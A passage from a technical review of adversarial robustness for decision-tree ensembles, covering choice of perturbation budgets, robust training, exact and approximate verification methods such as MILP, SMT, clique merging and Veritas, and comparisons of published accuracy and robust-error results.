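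$$\min_{\|\delta\|_0\le K}yF(x+\delta)=yF(x)-\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{top }K}d_k.$$

For ensembles of deeper trees, exact verification is NP-complete under every norm.

Training has to change too, because scoring splits one at a time treats most of these attackers the same. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can use the whole budget on one feature, so the ambiguity set of a single split is the same as under ℓ∞. The difference appears only when the attacker has to cross several thresholds on different features. An ℓ0 attacker can move any point across any threshold, so every split is worthless under the worst-case score. The model then has to be protected by spreading its decision over many features. Wang and colleagues instead train on bounds that account for the budget shared across features, and report gains under other norms where training for ℓ∞ brought none.

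A proof for one norm sometimes covers another. Any perturbation within an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is also within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, so a certificate for that ℓ∞ budget covers all three. Converting an ℓ1 or ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ gives a much smaller budget. In the earlier example of Horváth and colleagues' smoothing method, the ℓ2 distance of 0.32 guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.32/√784, or about 0.011, on a 784-pixel image.

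### Choosing ε by attacking an ordinary forest

Researchers who keep a single ε still have to pick its value, and according to Gerlach and colleagues, earlier work did so arbitrarily for each dataset. Their alternative is to look for the ε at which attacks on an ordinary random forest start to succeed. They define the success rate as

$$\eta(\varepsilon)=1-\frac{\text{adversarial accuracy at }\varepsilon}{\text{accuracy}}$$

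and aim for 10%, so that an attacker can flip about one in ten correct predictions. They keep the target low because detectors would probably notice larger changes.

1. Tune and train an ordinary forest on 80% of the data.
2. For a trial value of ε, use a MILP solver to find out which of the remaining inputs an attacker can flip.
3. Compute the success rate and use it to estimate a better ε.
4. Repeat until the rate is within two percentage points of the target, or ε hardly changes.

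The search stores the smallest successful perturbation for each input, so later rounds can skip many inputs. The forest stands in for the models that will be tested later. It has to be trained in the ordinary way, because a robustly trained forest would depend on the choice of ε. On the larger datasets, deeper trees led to smaller values of ε, but the number of trees made little difference. A forest with a tenth of the trees could therefore save much of the solver's time.

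The table shows the average ε from ten runs. The last two columns come from a later experiment, in which Gerlach and colleagues tuned new forests for both accuracy and robustness and attacked them at the chosen ε.

| Dataset | Chosen ε | Accuracy, then adversarial accuracy | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.06 | 0.73, 0.70 | 4% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.97, 0.86 | 11% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92, 0.83 | 10% |
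| Microsoft Malware | 0.007 | 0.58, 0.41 | 29% |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 0.85, 0.84 | 1% |
| IEEE CIS Fraud | 0.00015 | 0.77, 0.10 | 87% |

The 10% target doesn't carry over reliably from one forest to another, let alone to boosted trees. On the fraud data, the success rate probably rises so steeply around the chosen ε that it is much higher for a slightly different forest.

A bigger problem is that the procedure measures a model's weakness rather than an attacker's ability. A more fragile ordinary forest produces a smaller budget, which makes the test easier for a robustly trained model. The budget for German Credit is about 400 times that for IEEE CIS Fraud, but this doesn't mean loan applicants can alter their data 400 times as much as fraudsters can. If a scaled value of 1 stood for a payment of $10,000, the IEEE CIS Fraud budget would let a fraudster change the amount by $1.50.

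Such a small budget also rules out changes to categorical features. Gerlach and colleagues encode categories as numbers. With ten categories on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring codes are 0.11 apart, so a shift of 0.00015 cannot cross a split halfway between them. Kireev and colleagues used the same fraud data but assumed that the attacker could change only the payment card type, email domain and device type. A model certified at ε = 0.00015 may have no protection against that attacker.

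The procedure is more useful for comparing training methods, because it avoids budgets so small that every model passes or so large that every model fails. For a deployed system, the limits have to reflect what attackers can do and how much money or effort it takes.

### When the trained budget is wrong

The invented dataset from the earlier sections shows what can happen when the training budget is smaller or larger than the attacker's. Suppose the attacker's real budget is 0.1, and the modified XGBoost chooses a single split using one of three training budgets.

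| Training budget | Chosen split | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Feature A | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 0.1 | Feature B | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 0.35 | None | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

With a budget of 0.04, no point can cross the threshold on feature A, so robust training makes the same choice as ordinary training and gives no protection. With a budget of 0.35, the attacker can make either feature useless, so the model always predicts the same class.

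Experiments with real data show both problems. When Kireev and colleagues trained a neural network for a cost budget of 10 and attacked it with a budget of 1,000, the attacker made a large profit. *Treant* reports a milder result, with forests that were almost as robust when trained for a much smaller budget than the attacker's. But even the smallest training budget for the census data, 30 units, allowed four of the six rules, so these models had been trained against most kinds of change.

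Too large a budget can reduce accuracy without adding robustness. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained forests on RNA data with the four-case score. The best of 30 forests had a validation accuracy of 79.5% at ε = 0.2, compared with 91% at ε = 0.03. In the Twitter experiment, they widened the intervals step by step while keeping their proportions. As the widest interval grew from 0.12 to 0.32, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.9% and the average attack cost from 0.106 to 0.034. For another set of intervals with different proportions, the attack cost rose with the width, so the best width is hard to predict.

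A model trained with too large a perturbation budget can still get a high robustness score. On a dataset about engine misfires, one robustly trained forest seemed almost four times as robust as an ordinary one, measured by the average change to an input needed to make the forest misclassify it. But the robustly trained forest rarely predicted the minority class. Its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 90.5% for always predicting the majority class, and the area under its ROC curve was only 0.75.

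Assuming the wrong goal for the attacker can do harm even when the budget is reasonable. On the home-loan data, Kireev and colleagues trained networks with the same cost limit for every applicant, then tested them against a profit-seeking attacker. The training helped little, and with a limit of 4,000 it increased the attacker's average profit. Networks trained with limits that depended on the attacker's gain resisted both the profit-seeking attacker and one with a fixed cost limit.

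Even if the defender knows the attacker's real budget, training with a smaller or larger one may produce a more robust model, because the split scores are only approximate.

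## How is an already trained ensemble verified?

A verifier works with the thresholds and leaf values of a finished ensemble, so it works the same way after ordinary or robust training. It has to determine which leaves an attacker can reach and what their values add up to, which is easy for one tree but can be very slow for many.

### A single tree

A verifier can check a single tree by measuring the distance from the input to each leaf's box. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this distance is the largest change that any one feature needs to enter the box. The distance to the nearest leaf with a different label is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

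Take an input at (0.5, 0.45) and an invented tree with four leaves:

| Leaf | Box | Label | Change needed in $x_1$ | Change needed in $x_2$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1\le0.6$, $x_2\le0.2$ | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | $x_1\le0.6$, $x_2>0.2$ | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $x_1>0.6$, $x_2\le0.6$ | +1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | $x_1>0.6$, $x_2>0.6$ | −1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The input is in leaf 2, so the tree predicts $+1$. Leaf 3 is the closest other leaf, but it has the same label. The nearest leaf with label $-1$ is leaf 4, so the prediction is safe at $\varepsilon=0.1$ but not at $\varepsilon=0.2$.

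In their verification paper, Chen and colleagues do this in a single pass through the tree. Each split changes only one side of the box, so the algorithm only has to store the largest change needed so far. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes.

### Why several trees are harder

In an ensemble, the class depends on the sum of one leaf from each tree, so the attacker needs a combination of leaves whose total gives the wrong class. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* that ten trees with 64 leaves each have $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, combinations. Many of these are impossible because no input lies in all ten boxes at once, a restriction that the tree-by-tree bound ignores.

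Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a logic problem, into an ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true above 0.5, and each clause becomes a tree of depth 3. In each tree, the leaf where the clause is false outputs $-m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses, and the other leaves output $+1$.

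An input that makes every clause true gives a total of $m$. If any clause is false, the total is at most $-m+(m-1)=-1$. A fast way to tell whether an ensemble can output a positive number would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. But the proof only shows that some ensembles are hard to verify. Kantchelian and colleagues noted that the ones boosting produces might be easier in practice, and they wrote an exact method to find out.

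### Mixed-integer linear programming

Their method describes the ensemble in linear equations and inequalities and passes these to a general-purpose MILP solver. There are three kinds of variables:

- a 0-or-1 variable $p$ for each distinct split condition, which is 1 if the altered input satisfies it
- a variable $l$ for each leaf, which is 1 if the altered input ends up there
- under the ℓ∞ norm, a variable $b$ for the size of the perturbation

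The two stumps from the section on worst-case loss show what the constraints do. Stump 1 outputs $-1$ when $x<0.4$ and $+2$ otherwise, and stump 2 outputs $+2$ when $x<0.6$ and $-1$ otherwise. Let $p_1$ stand for $x<0.4$ and $p_2$ for $x<0.6$. Any number below 0.4 is also below 0.6, so the first constraint is $p_1\le p_2$. The next constraints tie the leaves to the splits:

$$l_1=p_1,\quad l_2=1-p_1,\quad l_3=p_2,\quad l_4=1-p_2.$$

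The last constraint requires a wrong prediction. For an input of class $+1$, this means that the margin must be zero or less:

$$-l_1+2l_2+2l_3-l_4=1+3(p_2-p_1)\le 0.$$

This is possible only if $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$, which would mean $x$ is below 0.4 but not below 0.6. The constraint $p_1\le p_2$ rules that out, so the program has no solution and no perturbation of any size can flip the prediction. The tree-by-tree bound of $-2$ came from this impossible combination.

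In deeper trees, a split below the root matters only if the input gets that far. Its constraint is therefore a pair of inequalities:

$$\sum_{\text{leaves on the true side}} l\ \le\ p\ \le\ 1-\sum_{\text{leaves on the false side}} l.$$

The solver then minimizes $b$, which must be at least as large as the change in every feature. The ensemble's output is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so the smallest change that moves a feature into an interval puts it just inside the nearest edge. The possible distances are therefore known in advance.

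Kantchelian and colleagues took "just inside" to mean 0.0001 inside, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. That distance is negligible for MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, but two-thirds of the perturbation budget of 0.00015 that Gerlach and colleagues chose for the IEEE CIS Fraud data.

Further constraints are easy to add. For example, if five features encode a category and exactly one of them must be 1, a single equation keeps the solver from returning an invalid attack that sets two of them to 1.

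However, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the model, according to Gerlach and colleagues. For an ordinary 300-tree ensemble on the HIGGS data, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 68 minutes per input. They also tried letting every variable take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This took 50 minutes, and the lower bound it proved was only about an eighth of the true distance.

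### The smallest perturbation, or a yes-or-no answer

The MILP finds the smallest harmful perturbation, but computing the robust error only requires knowing whether any harmful perturbation exists within $\varepsilon$. In the three-stump ensemble from the first section, the smallest harmful perturbation is just over 0.05 for input 7 and just over 0.3 for input 6. A yes-or-no check at $\varepsilon=0.1$ shows that input 7 is vulnerable and input 6 is safe, but doesn't show how close either input's smallest harmful perturbation is to 0.1.

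The yes-or-no version usually takes less computation, because the verifier can discard every leaf outside the permitted box and stop as soon as it finds a harmful input or proves that the margin stays positive. Repeating it in a binary search over budgets also gives the distance. Each result halves the range in which the distance can lie, so ten results narrow a range of 1 to about 0.001. If the verifier sometimes returns "unknown", treating this as "possibly vulnerable" still gives a valid lower bound on the distance.

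The distance takes longer to compute but is more useful when the attacker's budget is uncertain. Once the distance is known for every test input, the robust error at any $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the model already misclassifies or whose distance is at most $\varepsilon$.

### Logic solvers and box enumeration

Another general tool is an SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories), which checks whether a logical formula containing real numbers can be true. Devos and colleagues write each tree as a choice between its branches. With $W_1$ and $W_2$ as the outputs of the two stumps, the formula for the example is

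$$\begin{aligned}&[(x<0.4\wedge W_1=-1)\vee(x\ge0.4\wedge W_1=2)]\\ \wedge\ &[(x<0.6\wedge W_2=2)\vee(x\ge0.6\wedge W_2=-1)]\\ \wedge\ &(0.3\le x\le0.7)\wedge(W_1+W_2\le0),\end{aligned}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". If no values make the formula true, the input is safe. If some do, they are a harmful input.

Large ensembles produce formulas that are too hard to solve all at once. Devos and colleagues first remove the branches that the input limits make unreachable. If the solver still runs out of time, they split the input region in two at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, and try again on each half. The halves are independent, so several machines can share the work. An unfinished run can still be useful because it may have proved part of the region safe.

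*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), which divides the input space into boxes on which the whole ensemble has a constant output, without using a general solver. For the two stumps there are three boxes: below 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.6, and above 0.6. VoTE first tries a fast approximation and explores the combinations of paths only if the approximation is inconclusive. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found the tool practical for up to 25 trees on data with few features, far fewer than most boosted ensembles have.

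### Overlapping boxes as a graph

Chen and colleagues' 2019 method builds a graph with a point for every leaf that the attacker can reach, and connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so they are never connected. A possible combination of leaves is then a clique (a set of points that are all connected to one another) with one leaf from each tree.

This works because if every two boxes in a group overlap, all the boxes share a region. This is not true of all shapes. Three thin strips arranged in a triangle overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three. The leaves and the attacker's permitted region are all boxes, so checking that they overlap in pairs is enough.

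For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification takes at most

$$\min\{O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\}$$

steps. The second expression grows only polynomially with the number of trees if the number of features is fixed. With 100 trees, 16 leaves per tree and two features, it is $3{,}200^2$, or about ten million, while the first is about $10^{120}$. With the 784 features of an MNIST image, both are hopelessly large.

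### Merging trees step by step

Chen and colleagues therefore stop before computing the exact answer. They divide the trees into small groups, list the possible combinations of leaves within each group, and treat each combination as a leaf of one larger tree. Adding up the worst output of each group gives a tighter bound than the tree-by-tree sum. They can tighten the bound further by merging groups, until one group is left and the bound is exact.

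With the two stumps, a single merge is enough:

| Leaf of stump 1 | Leaf of stump 2 | Shared region | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x<0.4$ (−1) | $x<0.6$ (+2) | $x<0.4$ | +1 |
| $x\ge0.4$ (+2) | $x<0.6$ (+2) | $0.4\le x<0.6$ | +4 |
| $x\ge0.4$ (+2) | $x\ge0.6$ (−1) | $x\ge0.6$ | +1 |
| $x<0.4$ (−1) | $x\ge0.6$ (−1) | none | impossible |

The lowest possible sum is $+1$, so the merged bound proves that the input is safe.

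The bound depends on which trees are grouped together. In the three-stump ensemble, the first two stumps split on $x_1$ and the third on $x_2$. For input 6, merging the first two raises the bound from $-2$ to its exact value of 1. Merging the second and third leaves it at $-2$, because their leaves can occur in any combination. The method groups the trees in their existing order and doesn't search for the groups that would tighten the bound most.

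The table compares the bound with the exact distance for some of Chen and colleagues' ordinary ensembles. Distances and times are per-input averages over 500 inputs, or over 50 for the exact HIGGS figures.

| Dataset | Trees | Exact distance | MILP time | Distance proven by merging | Merging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |
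| HIGGS | 300 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.046 | 0.6 s |

Merging is much faster than the MILP on the larger models, and the distance it proves is between two-thirds of the true distance and nearly all of it. The MILP's running time doesn't depend on the number of trees alone. It takes far longer on the HIGGS model than on the MNIST model, although the HIGGS model has fewer trees. The HIGGS trees can be up to 8 levels deep, compared with 4 for MNIST.

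The paper's best-known result is for a robustly trained 200-tree ensemble that recognises all ten MNIST digits. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, merging certified that 78% of test images keep their correct prediction. Merging took 12.6 seconds per image, while the MILP took about ten minutes, averaged over only 50 images. The model classifies 98% of unaltered images correctly, so about 20% of images are classified correctly but not certified. Some of these may still be safe, because merging only gives a bound.

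### Searching for the worst combination

Each round of merging takes much longer than the one before, and if time runs out partway through a round, that round's work is lost. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020; published at ICML 2021) replaces merging with a search called Veritas, which improves the bound in many small steps.

Veritas builds combinations by choosing one leaf from each tree in turn. For an unfinished combination, it adds up the values of the leaves chosen so far and, for each remaining tree, the lowest value among the leaves that overlap with all the chosen ones. Finishing the combination cannot give a lower total. The search always continues with the combination that has the lowest total, and at every step that total is a lower limit on the margin.

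For the two stumps, the search starts at the tree-by-tree lower bound of $-2$. If it picks the left leaf of stump 1 ($-1$), only the left leaf of stump 2 ($+2$) is compatible, so the total is $+1$. If it picks the right leaf ($+2$), the lowest compatible leaf of stump 2 is $-1$, so the total is again $+1$. After one step the lower bound has risen from $-2$ to $+1$, which proves that the input is safe before the search has completed any combination of leaves.

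Veritas also looks for harmful inputs. If it gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, it finishes some combinations early, and each finished combination corresponds to a real input. The margin at that input is an upper limit on the lowest margin, and if it is zero or less, the input is a successful attack. When time runs out, the user therefore has both a lower and an upper limit on the lowest margin.

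Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5 per digit. For each of 1,260 pairs of an image and a wrong digit, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the model predict that digit. Each of the 12,600 bound calculations was limited to ten seconds. Veritas always gave a tighter bound on the model's output, and in 59% of the calculations it reached merging's best bound more than 1,000 times faster than merging did. But the tighter bounds increased the proven distance for only 15.5% of the pairs. The clearer gain is that Veritas could prove its distance was exact in 99% of cases.

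On randomly generated problems with up to 500 trees and a 30-second time limit, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging did. These problems can be harder than checking robustness because their limits on the input may leave nearly every leaf reachable.

Veritas handles several classes by comparing the true class with one wrong class at a time, as Andriushchenko and Hein do. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) observed in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that most attack and verification methods for tree ensembles were still designed for two classes.

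### Reusing work from one input to the next

All these methods start from scratch for every input. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that successful attacks on the same model mostly change the same few features. In 10,000 attacks on each of two models, one for MNIST and one for web spam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

Their method first attacks a small batch of inputs and counts which features change. For later inputs, it lets only the most frequently changed features vary, starting with the top 5%. This makes many branches unreachable, so the MILP solver or Veritas has a much smaller ensemble to search. A statistical test estimates how many attacks the restriction would miss. If it would miss too many, the method lets more features vary, up to 40% of them. The method ran 7.7 times faster than the original searches on average, and up to 35 times faster.

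A harmful input that this method finds in the smaller ensemble also works against the full one. If the search finds none, the original input may still be vulnerable, because an attacker might succeed by changing one of the other features. The method can then run the full search, which restores the guarantee. It therefore saves time mainly on vulnerable inputs, since safe inputs need the full search anyway and the short search adds to their total time.

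### Properties other than robustness

Chen and colleagues' method works for any box of permitted inputs, so it handles the previous section's separate limits for each feature without a new algorithm. It can also let one feature take any value while the others stay fixed, to check whether that feature alone could change a particular prediction.

Other properties compare two inputs. A lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. To check this, Devos and colleagues put two copies of the ensemble into one SMT formula, make the applicants identical except that the second has a higher income, and look for a case where the first gets the higher score. If no such case exists, the rule holds for every possible applicant. Veritas can handle similar problems, such as finding two people who differ only in sex or age and whose scores are as far apart as possible.

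Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define robustness as a rule for every possible input. This makes little sense, because any model that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. They also define a property that a useful model can satisfy for every input, namely that its output stays within a stated range.

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a more suspicious kind of boundary. A glitch occurs when one feature rises slightly and the output jumps up and back down, or down and back up. In their example, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. For three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature $i$, the size of the glitch is

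$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{x_i^+-x_i^-}.$$

The two stumps contain a glitch of size 15, because their sum rises from 1 to 4 at 0.4 and falls back to 1 at 0.6, a jump of 3 within a distance of 0.2. A robustness check would never detect this glitch, because the sum is always positive and so no perturbation can change the prediction.

Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in a breast-cancer model: as one measure of cell deformity increased, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and then rose again. Three oncologists confirmed the anomaly. Deciding whether a glitch of a given size exists is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. The researchers used a MILP with three copies of the ensemble, one for each of the three inputs in a glitch. For a model trained on ijcnn1, a public dataset with 22 features, they could determine whether a feature had a glitch in an average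 of 29 seconds. With the SMT solver Z3, they didn't get an answer for any of the 22 features within 5,000 seconds. The MILP also ran out of time on some larger models.

They also examined the training data near ordinary robustness failures. For 2,200 test points, Chen and colleagues' tool reported 258 failures in the ijcnn1 model. In 35 of these cases, training points with different labels lay within $\varepsilon$ of the test point, so the model may have found a real boundary between the classes. In 137 cases, all nearby training points had the same label, and in the other 86 there weren't enough nearby points to judge. On another model, 389 of 392 failures were near training points with different labels, so a high robust error there may reflect the data and the choice of $\varepsilon$ more than a flaw in the model.

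The income check above tests whether a tree ensemble is monotonic, that is, whether its output always moves in one direction as a feature rises. Devos and colleagues ran such a test on a small synthetic dataset in 2020, although Chandra and colleagues say that no tool checks tree ensembles for monotonicity. Other recent work concerns sensitivity, meaning whether changing a chosen set of features by any amount can alter a decision. A method for verifying it appeared in 2025, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) proposes a way to measure it.

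### What a verified test set does not prove

A proof that a rule holds for every possible input also covers future inputs, but verifying a test set only gives an estimate of the share of future inputs that the verifier would certify. If it certifies 780 of 1,000 random test inputs, it would probably certify between 75% and 81% of similar inputs. This range may be wrong if the data change after deployment.

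An attacker can also choose which input to start from. A fraudster can prepare several transactions and alter whichever is easiest to disguise. If 78% of inputs have a proof of robustness, the chance that at least one of ten random inputs has none is about 92%. Not all inputs without a proof are vulnerable, but the share of certified inputs can still make a system look much safer than it is against such an attacker.

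The owner can instead run the verifier on each new input when it arrives. Suppose an attacker has changed an input by at most $\varepsilon$, and the verifier proves that every point within $\varepsilon$ of the altered input gets the same prediction. The original input is one of those points, so the attack hasn't changed the prediction. Every attack within this limit that does change the prediction therefore produces an input that fails the check.

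For the MNIST model above, this would take several seconds per image and could hold back up to 22% of unaltered images as well. The check also can't establish whether a prediction is correct, because new inputs have no labels. If the model would have misclassified the original input, the wrong prediction can pass the check with a valid proof.

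## How much robustness does training buy, and what does it cost in accuracy?

On handwritten digits, robust training multiplies the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On some tabular data, the same method lowers accuracy by five to nine percentage points and improves robustness much less. The apparent size of both effects also depends on the perturbation budget a study chooses and how it measures robustness.

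### How much further the attacker has to go

On each of eleven datasets, Chen and colleagues trained two XGBoost ensembles with the same number of trees, one in the ordinary way and one with their four-case split score. They then attacked correctly classified test inputs, usually from a sample of 5,000, until each prediction changed, and averaged the sizes of the perturbations.

Their main attack needs only the predicted class. It uses binary search to measure how far an input must move in a given direction before the class changes, then looks for directions in which that distance is shorter. For the smaller two-class models, they also computed the smallest possible perturbation with the MILP. Each cell below lists the ordinary model first and the robust one second.

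| Dataset | Training ε | Accuracy | Average perturbation, attack | Average perturbation, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.3 | 98.0%, 98.0% | 0.072, 0.373 (5.18 times) | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.3%, 90.3% | 0.049, 0.156 (3.18 times) | – |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4%, 97.8% | 0.215, 0.411 (1.91 times) | 0.201, 0.406 (2.02 times) |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0%, 95.9% | 0.047, 0.054 (1.15 times) | 0.031, 0.037 (1.19 times) |
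| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5%, 88.0% | 0.053, 0.062 (1.16 times) | 0.034, 0.054 (1.59 times) |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0%, 70.9% | 0.014, 0.022 (1.57 times) | timed out |

On MNIST, robust training makes the perturbation needed to cause an error five times as large, with no loss of accuracy. On cod-rna, a dataset about RNA sequences, it raises the model's error rate from 3.5% to 12%, and the perturbation needed is only 1.16 or 1.59 times as large, depending on the measurement.

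The MILP figure is more reliable because an attack can only overestimate the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. Attacks seem to overestimate it more for ordinary models, which makes the gain from robust training look too small. On all five datasets where Chen and colleagues ran both methods, MILP gave the larger ratio, and the difference was widest for MNIST 2s versus 6s (4.92 times with MILP, 2.42 with the attack). For an ordinary 300-tree HIGGS ensemble, the same group's verification paper reports an exact average smallest perturbation of 0.0028, a fifth of the attack's 0.014. The true gains on MNIST and HIGGS may therefore be larger than the table shows.

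The choice of inputs, by contrast, favours the robust cod-rna model. The average includes only correctly classified inputs, so it leaves out the additional 8.5% of inputs that this model gets wrong even without an attack. If we give every misclassified input a distance of zero, the MILP ratio falls from 1.59 to about 1.45 and the attack's ratio from 1.16 to about 1.07.

The owner also can't tell from an average distance how many inputs are safe at a given budget. The robust MNIST model has an average distance of 0.373, which is above its training budget of 0.3. But when Andriushchenko and Hein ran an exact solver on the ten-digit model that Chen and colleagues had provided, they found a robust error of 31.2% at ε = 0.3.

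### Errors at a fixed budget

Andriushchenko and Hein compared the methods by clean error and exact robust error. All the ensembles below have trees of depth 4. Each cell gives the clean error and then the robust error.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Four-case score | Bound-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7%, 81.0% | 0.7%, 13.1% | 0.7%, 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7%, 55.2% | 22.1%, 40.3% | 27.3%, 35.7% |
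| cod-rna | 0.025 | 3.4%, 41.6% | 10.2%, 24.2% | 6.9%, 21.3% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.4%, 89.6% | 0.5%, 6.9% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 100 or roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9%, 6.0% | 1.5%, 9.7% | 2.6%, 4.7% |

(For the ordinary cod-rna model, the paper's main results give a robust error of 37.6%. Its fuller results list 37.6% as the attack's figure and 41.6% as the exact one.)

The four-case score achieves most of the improvement on the first four datasets, though it provides no guarantee. On the traffic signs, it produced a less robust model than ordinary training did. Bound-based training had the lowest robust error on all eight datasets in the study. It often reduces clean accuracy more than the four-case score does, but on cod-rna it has lower clean error and lower robust error. The cod-rna test set has 271,617 inputs, while the breast-cancer test set has only 137, so the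 gap there between 13.1% and 6.6% is nine patients.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the perturbation budgets (ε) that Andriushchenko and Hein chose. For diabetes and cod-rna, they used smaller values than Chen and colleagues so that robust models could have a clean error close to that of ordinary models. On cod-rna they cut ε from 0.2 to 0.025, but bound-based training still doubled the clean error.

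Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers who succeed whenever success is possible. The overall error is then

$$(1-q)\cdot\text{clean error}+q\cdot\text{robust error}.$$

If robust training raises the clean error by $a$ and lowers the robust error by $b$, it reduces the overall error when

$$q>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For bound-based training on the digits, $a$ is 0.3 points and $b$ is 85.8, so robust training reduces total errors if more than about one input in 290 is an attack. The threshold is 15% on cod-rna and 57% on the traffic signs. On breast cancer, robust training caused no measured loss of accuracy. The formula treats every error as equally bad, which is rarely true in fraud detection or medical diagnosis.

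### Diabetes and the constant predictor

On the diabetes data, bound-based training lowers the robust error from 55.2% to 35.7% (55 of 154 test patients), which is no better than always answering "no". About 35% of the people in this dataset have diabetes, so a model that always answers "no" has a robust error of about 35% at any perturbation budget. Without an attack, the ensemble from bound-based training does better than that constant answer, with an error of 27.3% against about 35%. The ordinary ensemble and the four-case ensemble both do worse than the constant answer under attack.

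Smaller models did slightly better. A four-case ensemble of three stumps had a clean error of 23.4% and a robust error of 30.5%, while a single stump trained on the exact worst-case loss had 27.3% and 31.8%. This is weak evidence because the test set is so small that the difference between 30.5% and 35.7% is only eight patients.

Guo and colleagues later ran tests on the same dataset at the same nominal budget, averaging over 25 train-and-test splits. The robust error was 33.7% for their own PRAdaBoost, 34.2% for a forest of GROOT trees and 37.2% for Andriushchenko and Hein's method. None of these is clearly better than always answering "no", so there may be little room for any method to improve on this dataset at this budget.

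### Ten classes, and a comparison with neural networks

For the full ten-class image datasets, Andriushchenko and Hein let the trees grow up to 30 levels deep and added copies of the training images shifted by one pixel. Their models had exact robust errors of 12.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 23.2% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1. The four-case models had 31.2% and 65.1%, but their trees were only 8 levels deep, and Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. The two papers report different clean errors for the four-case model on Fashion-MNIST (14.4% in Andriushchenko and Hein's results, 9.7% in Chen and colleagues'), so the models may not be the same.

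Andriushchenko and Hein compared these results with those of convolutional neural networks, the usual choice for images, that were also trained for provable robustness. They added CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using trees of depth 4. For networks, the table gives a range from the error under attack to the certified bound.

| Dataset | Model | Clean error | Robust error |
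|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| | Network trained for easier verification | 2.7% | 8.0% to 19.3% |
| | Network trained on interval bounds | 1.7% | 6.1% to 8.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Boosted trees | 14.2% | 23.2% |
| | Network trained for large linear regions | 14.5% | 26.6% to 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Boosted trees | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| | Network trained on interval bounds | 50.5% | 65.2% to 68.0% |

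The paper describes the trees as competitive with the networks, but its comparison favours the trees because it sets their exact error against upper bounds on the networks' error. On MNIST, the first network has the same clean error as the trees, and its true robust error could be lower or higher than the trees' 12.5%. The trees do clearly better than the network on Fashion-MNIST. Networks trained with interval bounds, which are computed by passing the whole box of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer, do clearly better than the trees on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

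These results date from 2019. Certified training for neural networks has improved since then, so the table doesn't show which kind of model leads now. Guo and colleagues compared their 2022 tree ensembles only with other tree methods and only on pairs of classes.

Image benchmarks also make models that rely on a few pixels look more robust than they are. On one traffic-sign task, Andriushchenko and Hein trained ensembles that relied almost entirely on a few pixels. They warn that shifting the images by several pixels would ruin the models' performance, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not cover such a shift.

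### Why the published methods are hard to rank

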